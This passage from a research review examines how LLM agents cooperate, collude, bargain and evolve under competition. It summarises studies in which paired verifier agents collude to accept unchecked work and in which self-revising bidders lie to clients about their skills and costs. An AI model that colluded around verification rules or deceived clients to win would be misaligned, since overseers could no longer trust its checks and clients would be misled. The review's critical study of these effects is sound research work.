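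In a direct test of the idea, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game raised its cooperation in that game from 50.3% to 99.9% at a history length of 80. Cooperation also rose in the games the model had not trained on, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. The cooperative move has a different label in the traveler's dilemma, so the model had not just memorised a label.

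The fine-tuned model may still have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. The researchers selected the training examples by style of reasoning, regardless of the chosen action, but 98% of the examples in that style ended in cooperation. An agent that always cooperated would also score 100% against a copy of itself. A better test would pit the fine-tuned model against a persistent defector to see whether it still protects itself, or compare it with a model trained on cooperative moves backed by a different kind of reasoning.

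The strongest test changed the contents of the history but kept its length at 80 rounds. In the trust game, the researchers replaced the oldest 78 rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation and left the last two real.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | Only 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
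| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

A long prompt is evidently not harmful in itself. The last column, which comes from the main experiment and is not part of the paper's own comparison, shows that all five models cooperated more with 78 false records of cooperation than with no old records. So the invented history both removed old grievances and gave the agents a reason to trust each other, which they acted on. Most of the improvement disappeared when the history contained 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones.

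Another test paired agents with unequal memories. In the trust game, for all five models tested, an agent with a history length of 2 cooperated more than its partner with a length of 80, by 10 to 28 points. The long-memory agent was always the second player, though, and the two roles have different payoffs, so some of the gap may come from the role. In the three-player public goods game, a lone short-memory GPT-OSS-20B agent contributed 37.7% of the time, while its two long-memory partners contributed 5.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe distrust spreading through the group, but Llama-4-Scout is a counterexample, since its groups contributed 82.6% of the time when all three agents had short memories and about 90% when one or two had long ones.

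Finally, the researchers told the agents to give their move without reasoning. At a length of 80, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of trust-game moves when it reasoned first and in 100% when it did not. The paper highlights the game with the biggest difference for each model, which exaggerates the pattern. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at that length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose only from 20.6% to 25.3%. Gemma contributed to the public good 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Reasoning over a bad record often lowers cooperation, but removing the reasoning does not reliably raise it.

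A shorter memory is enough to reduce cooperation when some defections are accidental. Hishiki and colleagues placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulated space where they could move towards or away from one another and played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Half began as defectors, and the program flipped 3% of moves at random. When the agents had personality scores in their prompts, cooperation fell from 89.9% with no history to 26.0% with one round per neighbour and 7.8% with three. Without personalities, it fell from 96.2% to 50.9%. Even with no history, these agents could see each neighbour's current move, which may explain why they mostly cooperated in that condition while the agents in *The Memory Curse* mostly did not.

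### Collusion that outlasts its reward

In the work covered so far, cooperation between the agents is the good outcome. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied a case where the operator would want it to stop. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each test a piece of code and report whether it has a bug. They exchange short messages and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules require each verdict to be based on the other agent's complete test log. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and each message can hold only 200, so an agent can comply only by rejecting. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the other's work was correct, and the work usually is correct, so accepting earns more points on average.

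An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. With the reward, many pairs began by rejecting summaries and gradually came to accept them. Cahyono saved each pair's full record after its second collusive episode, then restarted from that record several times, changing one thing each time. Every version of a pair therefore had the same past, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The table gives the percentage of collusive episodes after each change, from 15 pairs per model.

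| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66 | 100 | 90 |
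| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, chat deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the incentive had little effect on two of the models and a moderate effect on GPT-6-Luna. Wiping both memories ended the collusion in every pair. Deleting only one part usually did not, because the agents had stored much the same lesson in several places. Five of the Gemini pairs had started with an explicit agreement in the chat, and without the chat they still colluded in 96% of episodes. Collusion fell to 22% of episodes among the ten Gemini pairs that had drifted into it without an agreement.

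Cahyono also replaced one agent with a fresh copy that had no memory. When the reward was stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. The old agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept unverified work too. Within five episodes, collusion had returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, against 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh, and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, against 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in all 15 runs whether one or both agents were fresh. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

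Lifting the character limit, which had caused the collusion, worked immediately. When the experimenters did this and planted faults in Bob's work, formerly colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Unlike the table, this test measures whether Alice can reject bad work when she has the full log, but it shows that her old habit of accepting did not stop her from reading the evidence.

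"Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour. The agents could not get any work approved if they followed the rule, so they settled on a sensible substitute. In a side experiment with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked whether the full log had arrived, and none of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie, even though an honest "no" lost the partner 10 points. Cahyono accepts that the habit was a reasonable adaptation when it began and sees its persistence as the problem.

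### Does memory preserve any pattern?

Longer memory destroys cooperation in *The Memory Curse* but sustains it in *Sticky Collusion*. Both results may occur because memory preserves whatever pattern has already formed. Agents would then keep retaliating when the record is full of defections and keep accepting when it is full of mutual acceptance.

The history length would then determine how hard a pattern is to escape. Suppose two agents have been defecting for a long time and then both cooperate twice. If the history length is 2, their record now shows only cooperation, but if it is 80, the record still includes 78 rounds of defection. Gemma's reasoning in the trust game fits this account. It proposed switching to cooperation to break the cycle when it saw two rounds, but when it saw 80, it called its opponent's behaviour "unwavering" and kept defecting. The results with invented histories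 also fit, since agents cooperated when given false records of cooperation.

This reading is an inference, because neither study tested it across both settings. The studies used different models and tasks, and Cahyono never varied the length of a history of retaliation. Two of the *Sticky Collusion* controls are also evidence against the simplest version of this reading, that agents merely repeat the past. In one, Cahyono cut off the records before the first collusive episode, leaving mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts.

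In the other control, a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, the agents could see only their most recent episodes after the reward stopped. When they could see the last five, collusion continued in 24% of the next five episodes, then disappeared once the rewarded episodes were no longer visible. With the full history, it stayed at 72%. The later, unrewarded episodes of collusion were not enough to sustain it. These agents seem to have learned from past episodes what had been rewarded or counted as acceptable, and they readily dropped a past pattern when a new rule gave them a reason to.

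It is uncertain how far this carries over to sellers. Cahyono tried the same method on five Bertrand markets, each with two GPT-6-Luna sellers. Prices were high in all five. In three, they settled in a band around the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit, which Cahyono counted as collusion. In the other two, they stayed above that price. When both sellers in the three colluding markets kept their memories, prices stayed in the band in all 30 of the following periods, compared with only 9 of 30 when a fresh agent replaced one seller. But the fresh sellers opened above even the joint-profit price, so losing the memory ended the pattern without lowering prices for buyers.

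## Where an advantage over rivals comes from

An agent can learn how its rivals behave from its record of past rounds. If it has seen which houses a rival competed for, it can guess what that rival wants and plan around it. But it may also win because it uses the same knowledge better than its rivals do, runs on a stronger model, has a better bargaining position or replies faster. Experiments often change several of these factors together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

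### Guessing what a rival wants

Opponent profiling means inferring a rival's preferences or strategy from its behaviour. In HARBOR, the house auction whose bidders have personas, Jiang and colleagues had the main agent keep a profile of each rival. The profile has ten weights between -1 and 1, one for each possible persona, all starting at 0. After each sale, the agent reads the house's description and the record of bids, then updates the weights. If a rival kept raising its bid for a city flat, the weight on "Urban Dwellers" should go up. If the rival showed no interest, the agent can lower the weights of the personas that the flat would suit, even below zero.

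To score a profile, the researchers turn the weights into probabilities. They add the size of the lowest weight to all ten, so that none is negative, and divide each by the new total. They then compute the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(G ‖ P) = Σ G ln(G / P)

Here G is the rival's true persona and P is the agent's guess. If the rival has a single persona, G is 1 for that persona and 0 for the rest, and the divergence is -ln of the probability that the agent gave to that persona. A perfect guess scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

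Suppose there are only three personas and the agent's weights are 0.6, -0.2 and 0.1. Adding 0.2 to each gives 0.8, 0 and 0.3, which total 1.1, so the probabilities are 0.727, 0 and 0.273. If the first persona is the true one, the divergence is -ln 0.727, or about 0.32. If the third is true, the divergence is about 1.30, which is worse than the 1.10 from giving each persona a probability of one third. With HARBOR's ten personas, equal probabilities give a divergence of about 2.30.

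A single bad guess can dominate this score's average over five runs. The persona with the lowest weight always gets a probability of 0, which the researchers replace with 10⁻¹² to keep the logarithm finite, so an agent that ranked the true persona last would score about 28. The score can also make a good profile look poor. In one example from the paper, the agent gave a rival 0.8 for "Urban Dwellers", the joint highest weight, and -0.9 for "Rural Home Seekers". Adding 0.9 to every weight shrinks the relative differences between them, so "Urban Dwellers" gets a probability of only 0.165. If that was the rival's true persona, the divergence is 1.80, not far below the score for an even guess, although the weights clearly show which houses the rival is likely to want.

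Profiles became more accurate as the number of houses matching each rival's persona rose from zero to four, since a rival with nothing it likes to bid on reveals little about its tastes. The agent also scored better against rivals that mixed two personas, which Jiang and colleagues suggest are more predictable. But some of the difference comes from the scoring, in which lower is better, because an even guess scores 1.60 against a mixed rival and 2.30 against a rival with one persona. Profiling worked well with fewer than five bidders but got worse as more joined, which the researchers attribute to the longer bidding records.

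### What the knowledge was worth

Theory of mind is reasoning about what another agent wants or believes. In second-order theory of mind, an agent reasons about what another agent believes about it. For example, an agent that thinks a rival has noticed that it prefers farms might bid on city flats to mislead the rival.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether such reasoning gives an agent an advantage, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all three bidders. Some versions of the main agent also had a strategy module, an extra prompt before each bid. The prompt advised the agent not to let competitors win too easily, to bid up houses that a competitor valued, to remember that losing bidders pay nothing, and to stop when the profit margin was $300 or less. The agent then had to choose one of six actions, such as raising the bid to drain a competitor's budget, and explain its choice. In the paper's example,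 the agent kept bidding on a low-priority house because its profile of a rival suggested that the rival would pay more.

The table gives each bidder's profit as a share of the maximum possible profit. The last column is their sum.

| What the main agent had | Main agent | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theory of mind | 23.45% | 24.08% | 22.27% | 69.80% |
| Rivals' true personas | 26.18% | 24.76% | 24.89% | 75.83% |
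| Inferred personas and strategy | 32.54% | 21.14% | 22.08% | 75.76% |
| True personas and strategy | 35.81% | 21.32% | 22.03% | 79.16% |
| Second-order reasoning, while all three profiled and used strategy | 22.68% | 24.42% | 25.01% | 72.11% |

Knowing the rivals' true personas added only 2.73 points, which could easily be chance with five runs per condition. It also did not help the main agent finish ahead of its rivals, as all three scored 25.00 on TrueSkill, a rating based on who beats whom. The strategy module added another 9.63 points when combined with the true personas, and using inferred personas instead of true ones took away 3.27 points.

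These results don't establish whether strategy matters more than knowledge of the rivals' personas, because no condition had the strategy module without that knowledge. The module might have added nearly ten points on its own, or it might have been useless without a profile to act on. Some of its advice, such as when to stop bidding, doesn't depend on knowing the rivals. Separating the two contributions would require testing an agent with the same advice and a blank profile.

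The rivals' losses explain only a small part of the main agent's gain. With true personas and strategy, it earned 12.36 points more than in the baseline, while the two rivals together earned 3.00 points less. If every house sold, about three quarters of the gain came from lower payments to sellers. Draining rivals' budgets could reduce these payments if it lowered later prices enough to outweigh the higher prices early on. Advice that simply helped the agent make better choices about which houses to compete for could also reduce them.

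The advantage disappeared in the last condition, where the rivals also had profiling and strategy modules. Only the main agent used second-order reasoning, and it earned slightly less than either rival. Jiang and colleagues conclude that theory of mind has to be paired with expert strategy, but the main agent had both here. A simpler explanation is that it did well earlier because it had tools its rivals lacked. The experiment doesn't show whether second-order reasoning itself helped or hurt, because there was no condition in which all three bidders had the same modules and none used second-order reasoning.

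### Knowing without acting

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, came closer to isolating the value of knowledge. A buyer and a seller, both running on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these terms. Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, but no advice on how to use it. Each condition had 100 negotiations. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than its walk-away point, and 1 means it got everything it wanted.

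| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted seems to have helped the buyer, not the seller. The seller's drop of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The scores appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, the informed seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, so the information helped neither of them.

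In their written reasoning, the agents often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early in the negotiation. But sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000. One possible reason for these concessions is that language models trained to be helpful treat a list of a customer's wishes as a request.

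Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

A similar gap appears in much simpler games. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play repeated games with two possible moves against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate those probabilities from the language model's internal activations. Playing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the language model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's play was only 34.4% of the way from random to optimal.

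The probe's success doesn't prove that the models had information about the opponent that they failed to use. In this game, the opponent's strategy is close to the frequency of its past moves, and a simple predictor that saw only the raw game information did almost as well as the probe. The models also had to answer with a single letter, whereas most agents in real use can write out their reasoning first. The models' own stated estimates of the opponent's strategy are stronger evidence, because best replies to those estimates would also have done better than the models' actual play. Adding the probe's estimates to the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal but did not reliably improve their payoffs.

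### Keeping up with a rival that changes

A profile of a rival is useful only while it remains accurate. Sobotka and colleagues compared how the models' internal estimates changed after each new move with the change that probability theory prescribes. Agreement was good at first but fell to less than half its initial level by round 10, and the models increasingly underreacted to new evidence. This suggests that an agent late in a long match might be slow to notice a change in its rival's strategy.

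Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by replacing one programmed opponent with another partway through. The paper's introduction states that language models adapted more slowly than people, but its abstract and results table report the opposite. In the table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adjust and the human players took 5.4.

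Even the table is weak evidence, since only ten people took part. Its payoffs also look impossible if they are points per round. Under the stated rules, a player earns at most 3 points per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting. A model that cooperates 81.4% of the time against an unchanging opponent can average at most 3.37, but the table gives 4.25. It remains unclear from the study whether models or people notice a changed opponent sooner.

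### Playing styles and the conditions that suit them

Models also differ in how they respond to the same behaviour from a rival. Payne and Alloui-Cros, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied this in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments designed to imitate natural selection. Most began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten programmed strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. In each of a tournament's five phases, everyone played everyone else, and strategies with higher average scores per move then gained copies at the expense of the others.

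Each strategy's number of copies was multiplied by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to a whole number. A strategy with two copies that scored 20% above average would get 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which rounds to three. One that scored 10% above average would get 2.42 and stay at two. Rounding therefore often erased small advantages. This may partly explain why the population did not change in the tournament that used the newer models and a 25% chance that a match would end after each round.

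The newer models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. In long matches, which had a 10% chance of ending after each round, both cooperated in more than 85% of moves. GPT-4o-mini's trusting style gave it a small advantage there, and it grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. In short matches, where the chance was 75%, GPT-4o-mini died out by the third phase because it kept cooperating, while Gemini almost always defected and finished with 16 of the 24 copies.

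This difference did not come from paying more attention to the rival, which both models discussed in about three quarters of a sample of their written reasons for their moves. But Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in about 95% of its reasons, compared with 76% for GPT-4o-mini. In the sample from the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 reasons and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 10.

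The final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and had a 10% chance of ending after each round. It began with four copies each of the three language models, a random player and a program that estimated which of four simple strategies its opponent was using and played the best reply to it.

| Player | Cooperated after being exploited | Cooperated after exploiting the other | Final copies |
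|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 64.7% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.3% | 32.3% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.9% | 6 |
| Best-reply program | 3.6% | 48.0% | 6 |

Claude was the most forgiving of the three models and still finished ahead of GPT-4o-mini, so forgiveness alone did not decide the order. The program, which profiles its opponent and uses a rule to act on the profile, tied with Gemini. In the earlier 10% tournament with the newer models, the program grew from two copies to seven, more than any other player. It died out in the 75% tournament, where matches were usually too short for it to learn much about an opponent.

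Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could be chance. Gemini's takeover in the 75% tournament is much too large to be chance, and it fits the models' very different cooperation rates. All the models were small and are now old, so the styles they showed are probably weak evidence about their successors.

### Stronger models

Most of these experiments hold the model fixed or compare different companies' models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) instead randomly assigned people a strong or a weak agent and had the agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and the negotiating style they wanted. Each person received $100 to spend. Claude agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking with the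 people they represented.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

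People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than those with Haiku (p = 0.001). For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. The seller's and buyer's gains nearly cancel, so average prices would barely change if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus. Anthropic warns that the agents chose whom to trade with, so the price gaps may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

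People did not seem to notice the difference, though the evidence doesn't rule out that some could. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could hide unfair deals, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average about 4. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This split could be chance, but a sample of 28 could also miss a moderate preference.

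Instructions about bargaining style mattered much less than the model. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. However, models were assigned at random, while people chose their own bargaining style, and those who asked for hard bargaining may have had different goods to sell. The agents were also trading among colleagues, and one participant asked not to seem like a haggler.

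Other studies also found that stronger models bargain better, at least up to a point. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), models with more parameters got larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and the seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested whether this holds between companies, using 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of a product and the total payment, and only the buyer knew the demand for it.

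Among models from the same company, the stronger one got the better deal. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint gains and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' leading models, while Google's kept 48%. When two leading models from different companies swapped roles, the split changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. Project Deal compared only two Claude models, so it could not have detected differences between companies.

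Model strength had a clearer effect on total gains and on avoiding bad deals. The leading models captured 98.9% of the possible joint gains before counting the cost of delay, and the weakest group captured 91.0%. In 19.2% of the weakest group's negotiations, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, which never happened with the leading models. A weak agent can therefore cost its owner money even when its rival isn't especially capable.

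Liang and Xu also found a large effect of instructions, which seems to conflict with Project Deal. In their game, gains shrink with each round of delay, and the prompt tells both agents how heavily each side discounts later rounds. The more patient side loses less by waiting, so it can hold out for more. These stated levels of patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment deliberately produced in the split, though that share depends partly on how widely the researchers varied patience. Still, telling both agents that one side is more patient changes what each should accept, while an order to "negotiate hard" gives the other side no reason to concede.

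### Bargaining position and the first offer

In theory, a seller with no deadline and a good fallback, such as a second buyer who is ready to pay, should concede less than one who must sell today. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents mostly failed to use such advantages. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and the models generally conceded more when their position was strong than when it was weak. Only GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, conceded less when it had the advantage.

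The opening price seems to affect the final price more than it should. In the car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues found that the first price anyone proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weight each side put on price predicted it only weakly. Results from Project Deal are consistent with this. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed, while a Haiku agent asked $40 and accepted $35. Aggressive sellers' higher asking prices also explained most of their extra income. None of these comparisons isolated the effect of the opening price, and a seller with a better item would naturally ask for more.

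Being first can also help a seller regardless of price. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask about prices and services, and pay for one of the offers they receive. Each agent is supposed to find a business that meets all its customer's requirements at the lowest price.

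Customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business's place in the search results mattered much less. The leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses regardless of their order, while the small Qwen3-4B picked the third one listed 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

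If the businesses in the timing test were also identical, accepting the first offer saved time and cost the customer nothing. The habit costs the customer money when offers differ. Suppose a meal is worth $40 to a customer, the first suitable offer is $22 and a later one is $16. An agent that accepts the first offer leaves its customer with a gain of $18 instead of $24. The restaurant charging $16 loses the sale despite its lower price, so it would do better to reply faster than to cut its price further.

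A separate experiment in the same market suggests that such losses may be large. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, even though a longer list should have made it easier to find a good match. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that contacted more businesses as the list grew, did no better, so a wider search alone doesn't solve the problem.

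## How competition reshapes agents' prompts and training

A business whose agent keeps losing to rivals will probably change it. The owner might let the agent rewrite its own prompt, replace it with a copy of one that earns more, or train its model on messages that won. All three processes need differences between agents, a way of selecting which differences survive, and a prompt or set of weights that carries them forward. These processes can make harmful behaviour more common even if nobody wants it.

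Competition can make a harmful trait more common for two reasons. The trait may itself help an agent win, as when a lie secures a contract, or it may tend to occur together with another trait that does. In the second case an owner could in principle remove the harmful trait without losing sales, but in the first, removing it loses business unless buyers start to check what they read. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning (training by reward). The experiments on competing agents have mostly relied on before-and-after comparisons, which do not separate the two cases.

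### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent has a private profile with its true skills, costs and timetable, and the client sees only what the bidders write. In one scenario, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly promise both. One is a junior developer who would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other is a senior architect who could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

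After a session, the agent learns whether it won, reads the client's feedback, reflects on what it could have done better and rewrites its own instructions. It chooses the new wording based on its own interpretation of the result and uses it in later contests. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the client, and a separate GPT-4o auditor, which could see the private profiles, counted false claims.

The table shows the results when the instructions did not mention deception and only asked bidders to highlight their strengths.

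| Model | Wins before revision | Wins after | Contests with a lie before | Contests with a lie after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

Every model won more often after revising its instructions, and the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%. The agents can't have learned to lie from these revisions, because they already lied in 88% of contests beforehand. That share rose only to 94%. The share of turns containing a lie rose more, from 48% to 63%, so the revised instructions seem to have made agents lie more often within a contest. The revisions may also have improved the bids in ways unrelated to lying.

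In the contests before revision, each bidder sent a single message, so under the paper's formulas the share of contests with a lie should equal the share of turns with a lie. For Qwen, however, the two are 88% and 52%. The win rates are also strange. In Qwen's contests before revision, the first bidder won 8% of the time and the second won 4%, so the client apparently rejected both bids in most cases, although its published prompt asks it to name a winner. Some of the later gain may therefore have come from contracts that neither bidder would have won before, rather than from contracts taken from the rival.

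Ying and colleagues also steered the revisions in a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, all of which were allowed to deceive. They told the agent either that strict honesty was a disadvantage or that it should not lie, because being caught would ruin its reputation. Both kinds of guidance could produce winners. Gemini won every contest with the honest guidance, and Kimi won 90% with the deceptive guidance. The results differed when the researchers tried a strategy revised in one scenario in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all of the new contests with the deceptive guidance, while Qwen won 67% with the honest guidance. A promise to meet every requirement works for any contract, but an honest pitch has to include something that is true of the particular bidder and useful to the particular client.

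Even under the honest guidance, Gemini and Kimi still lied in about 40% of their turns, and the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 when they revised freely. The paper interprets the higher count as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although it defines the measure as the number of deceptive claims. The test therefore compares two kinds of partly dishonest bidder and doesn't measure how well a truthful one would do.

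Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that lying itself is favoured. The example contract gives a bidder an obvious reason to lie, and the agents describe deception as a choice in their written reflections. When they revised freely, Gemini chose deception in its reflections in 80% of turns and Qwen did so in 60%. The agents recognised all of their own lies when asked, except under the deceptive guidance, where Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of them. A stronger test would remove only the false claims from a winning bid and show it to the client again.

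Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that once most players use it, a few players doing something else cannot gain ground. Their experiment does not test this, because only the first bidder revised its instructions, and only once.

### Selection by bankruptcy

An agent in that experiment could see that lying might help it win. Pilgrim and colleagues removed that possibility in the market described earlier by giving agents no memory, no feedback and no knowledge of the payment rule. In each of 25 rounds, twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The copies differed only in their system prompts.

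Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a short word or part of a longer one) cost 1. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and a new one replaced it. To write the newcomer's prompt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Claude had no access to the payment rule, so it could not tailor the prompt to be profitable.

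When the market charged for tokens, selection worked through bankruptcy. Agents used 309 tokens on average in the first round. An agent that kept doing so would lose 309 − 100 = 209 units a round, have 164 left after round 4 and go bankrupt in round 5. At 160 tokens, the average by the last round, an agent would lose 60 units a round, have 40 left after round 16 and go bankrupt in round 17. An agent that used fewer than 100 tokens would make a profit every round, whatever answers it gave.

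When the market fined wrong answers, an agent earned 100 units for a correct answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it would lose 215 units a round on average. The typical agent therefore initially lost units at almost the same rate in both markets, but the markets rewarded opposite ways of stopping the loss.

The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version ten times. It had no payments, and each round the program removed two agents at random and copied random survivors.

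| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition matters because rewriting a prompt can change behaviour even without selection, an effect called mutation bias. Accuracy rose by 29 points in this condition. With ten runs, that rise could be chance (p = 0.12), but Claude may also tend to add instructions that lead to more careful work. If so, about half of the 57-point improvement under the fine might have happened without selection. Selection under the token charge would also have had to overcome this bias, so its effect would be larger than the fall from 37% to 10% suggests. The final accuracy under the charge was 57 points below that in the neutral condition. The extra tokens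 that agents used under the fine did not differ significantly from the neutral result, so selection may have had little to do with them.

Under the token charge, wrong answers were a side effect of selection for short output. They earned nothing extra, but prompts that shortened the output also stopped the model from writing out its working. Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from the market. The surviving prompts instructed agents to be "a silent calculator" or included the words "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single original prompt.

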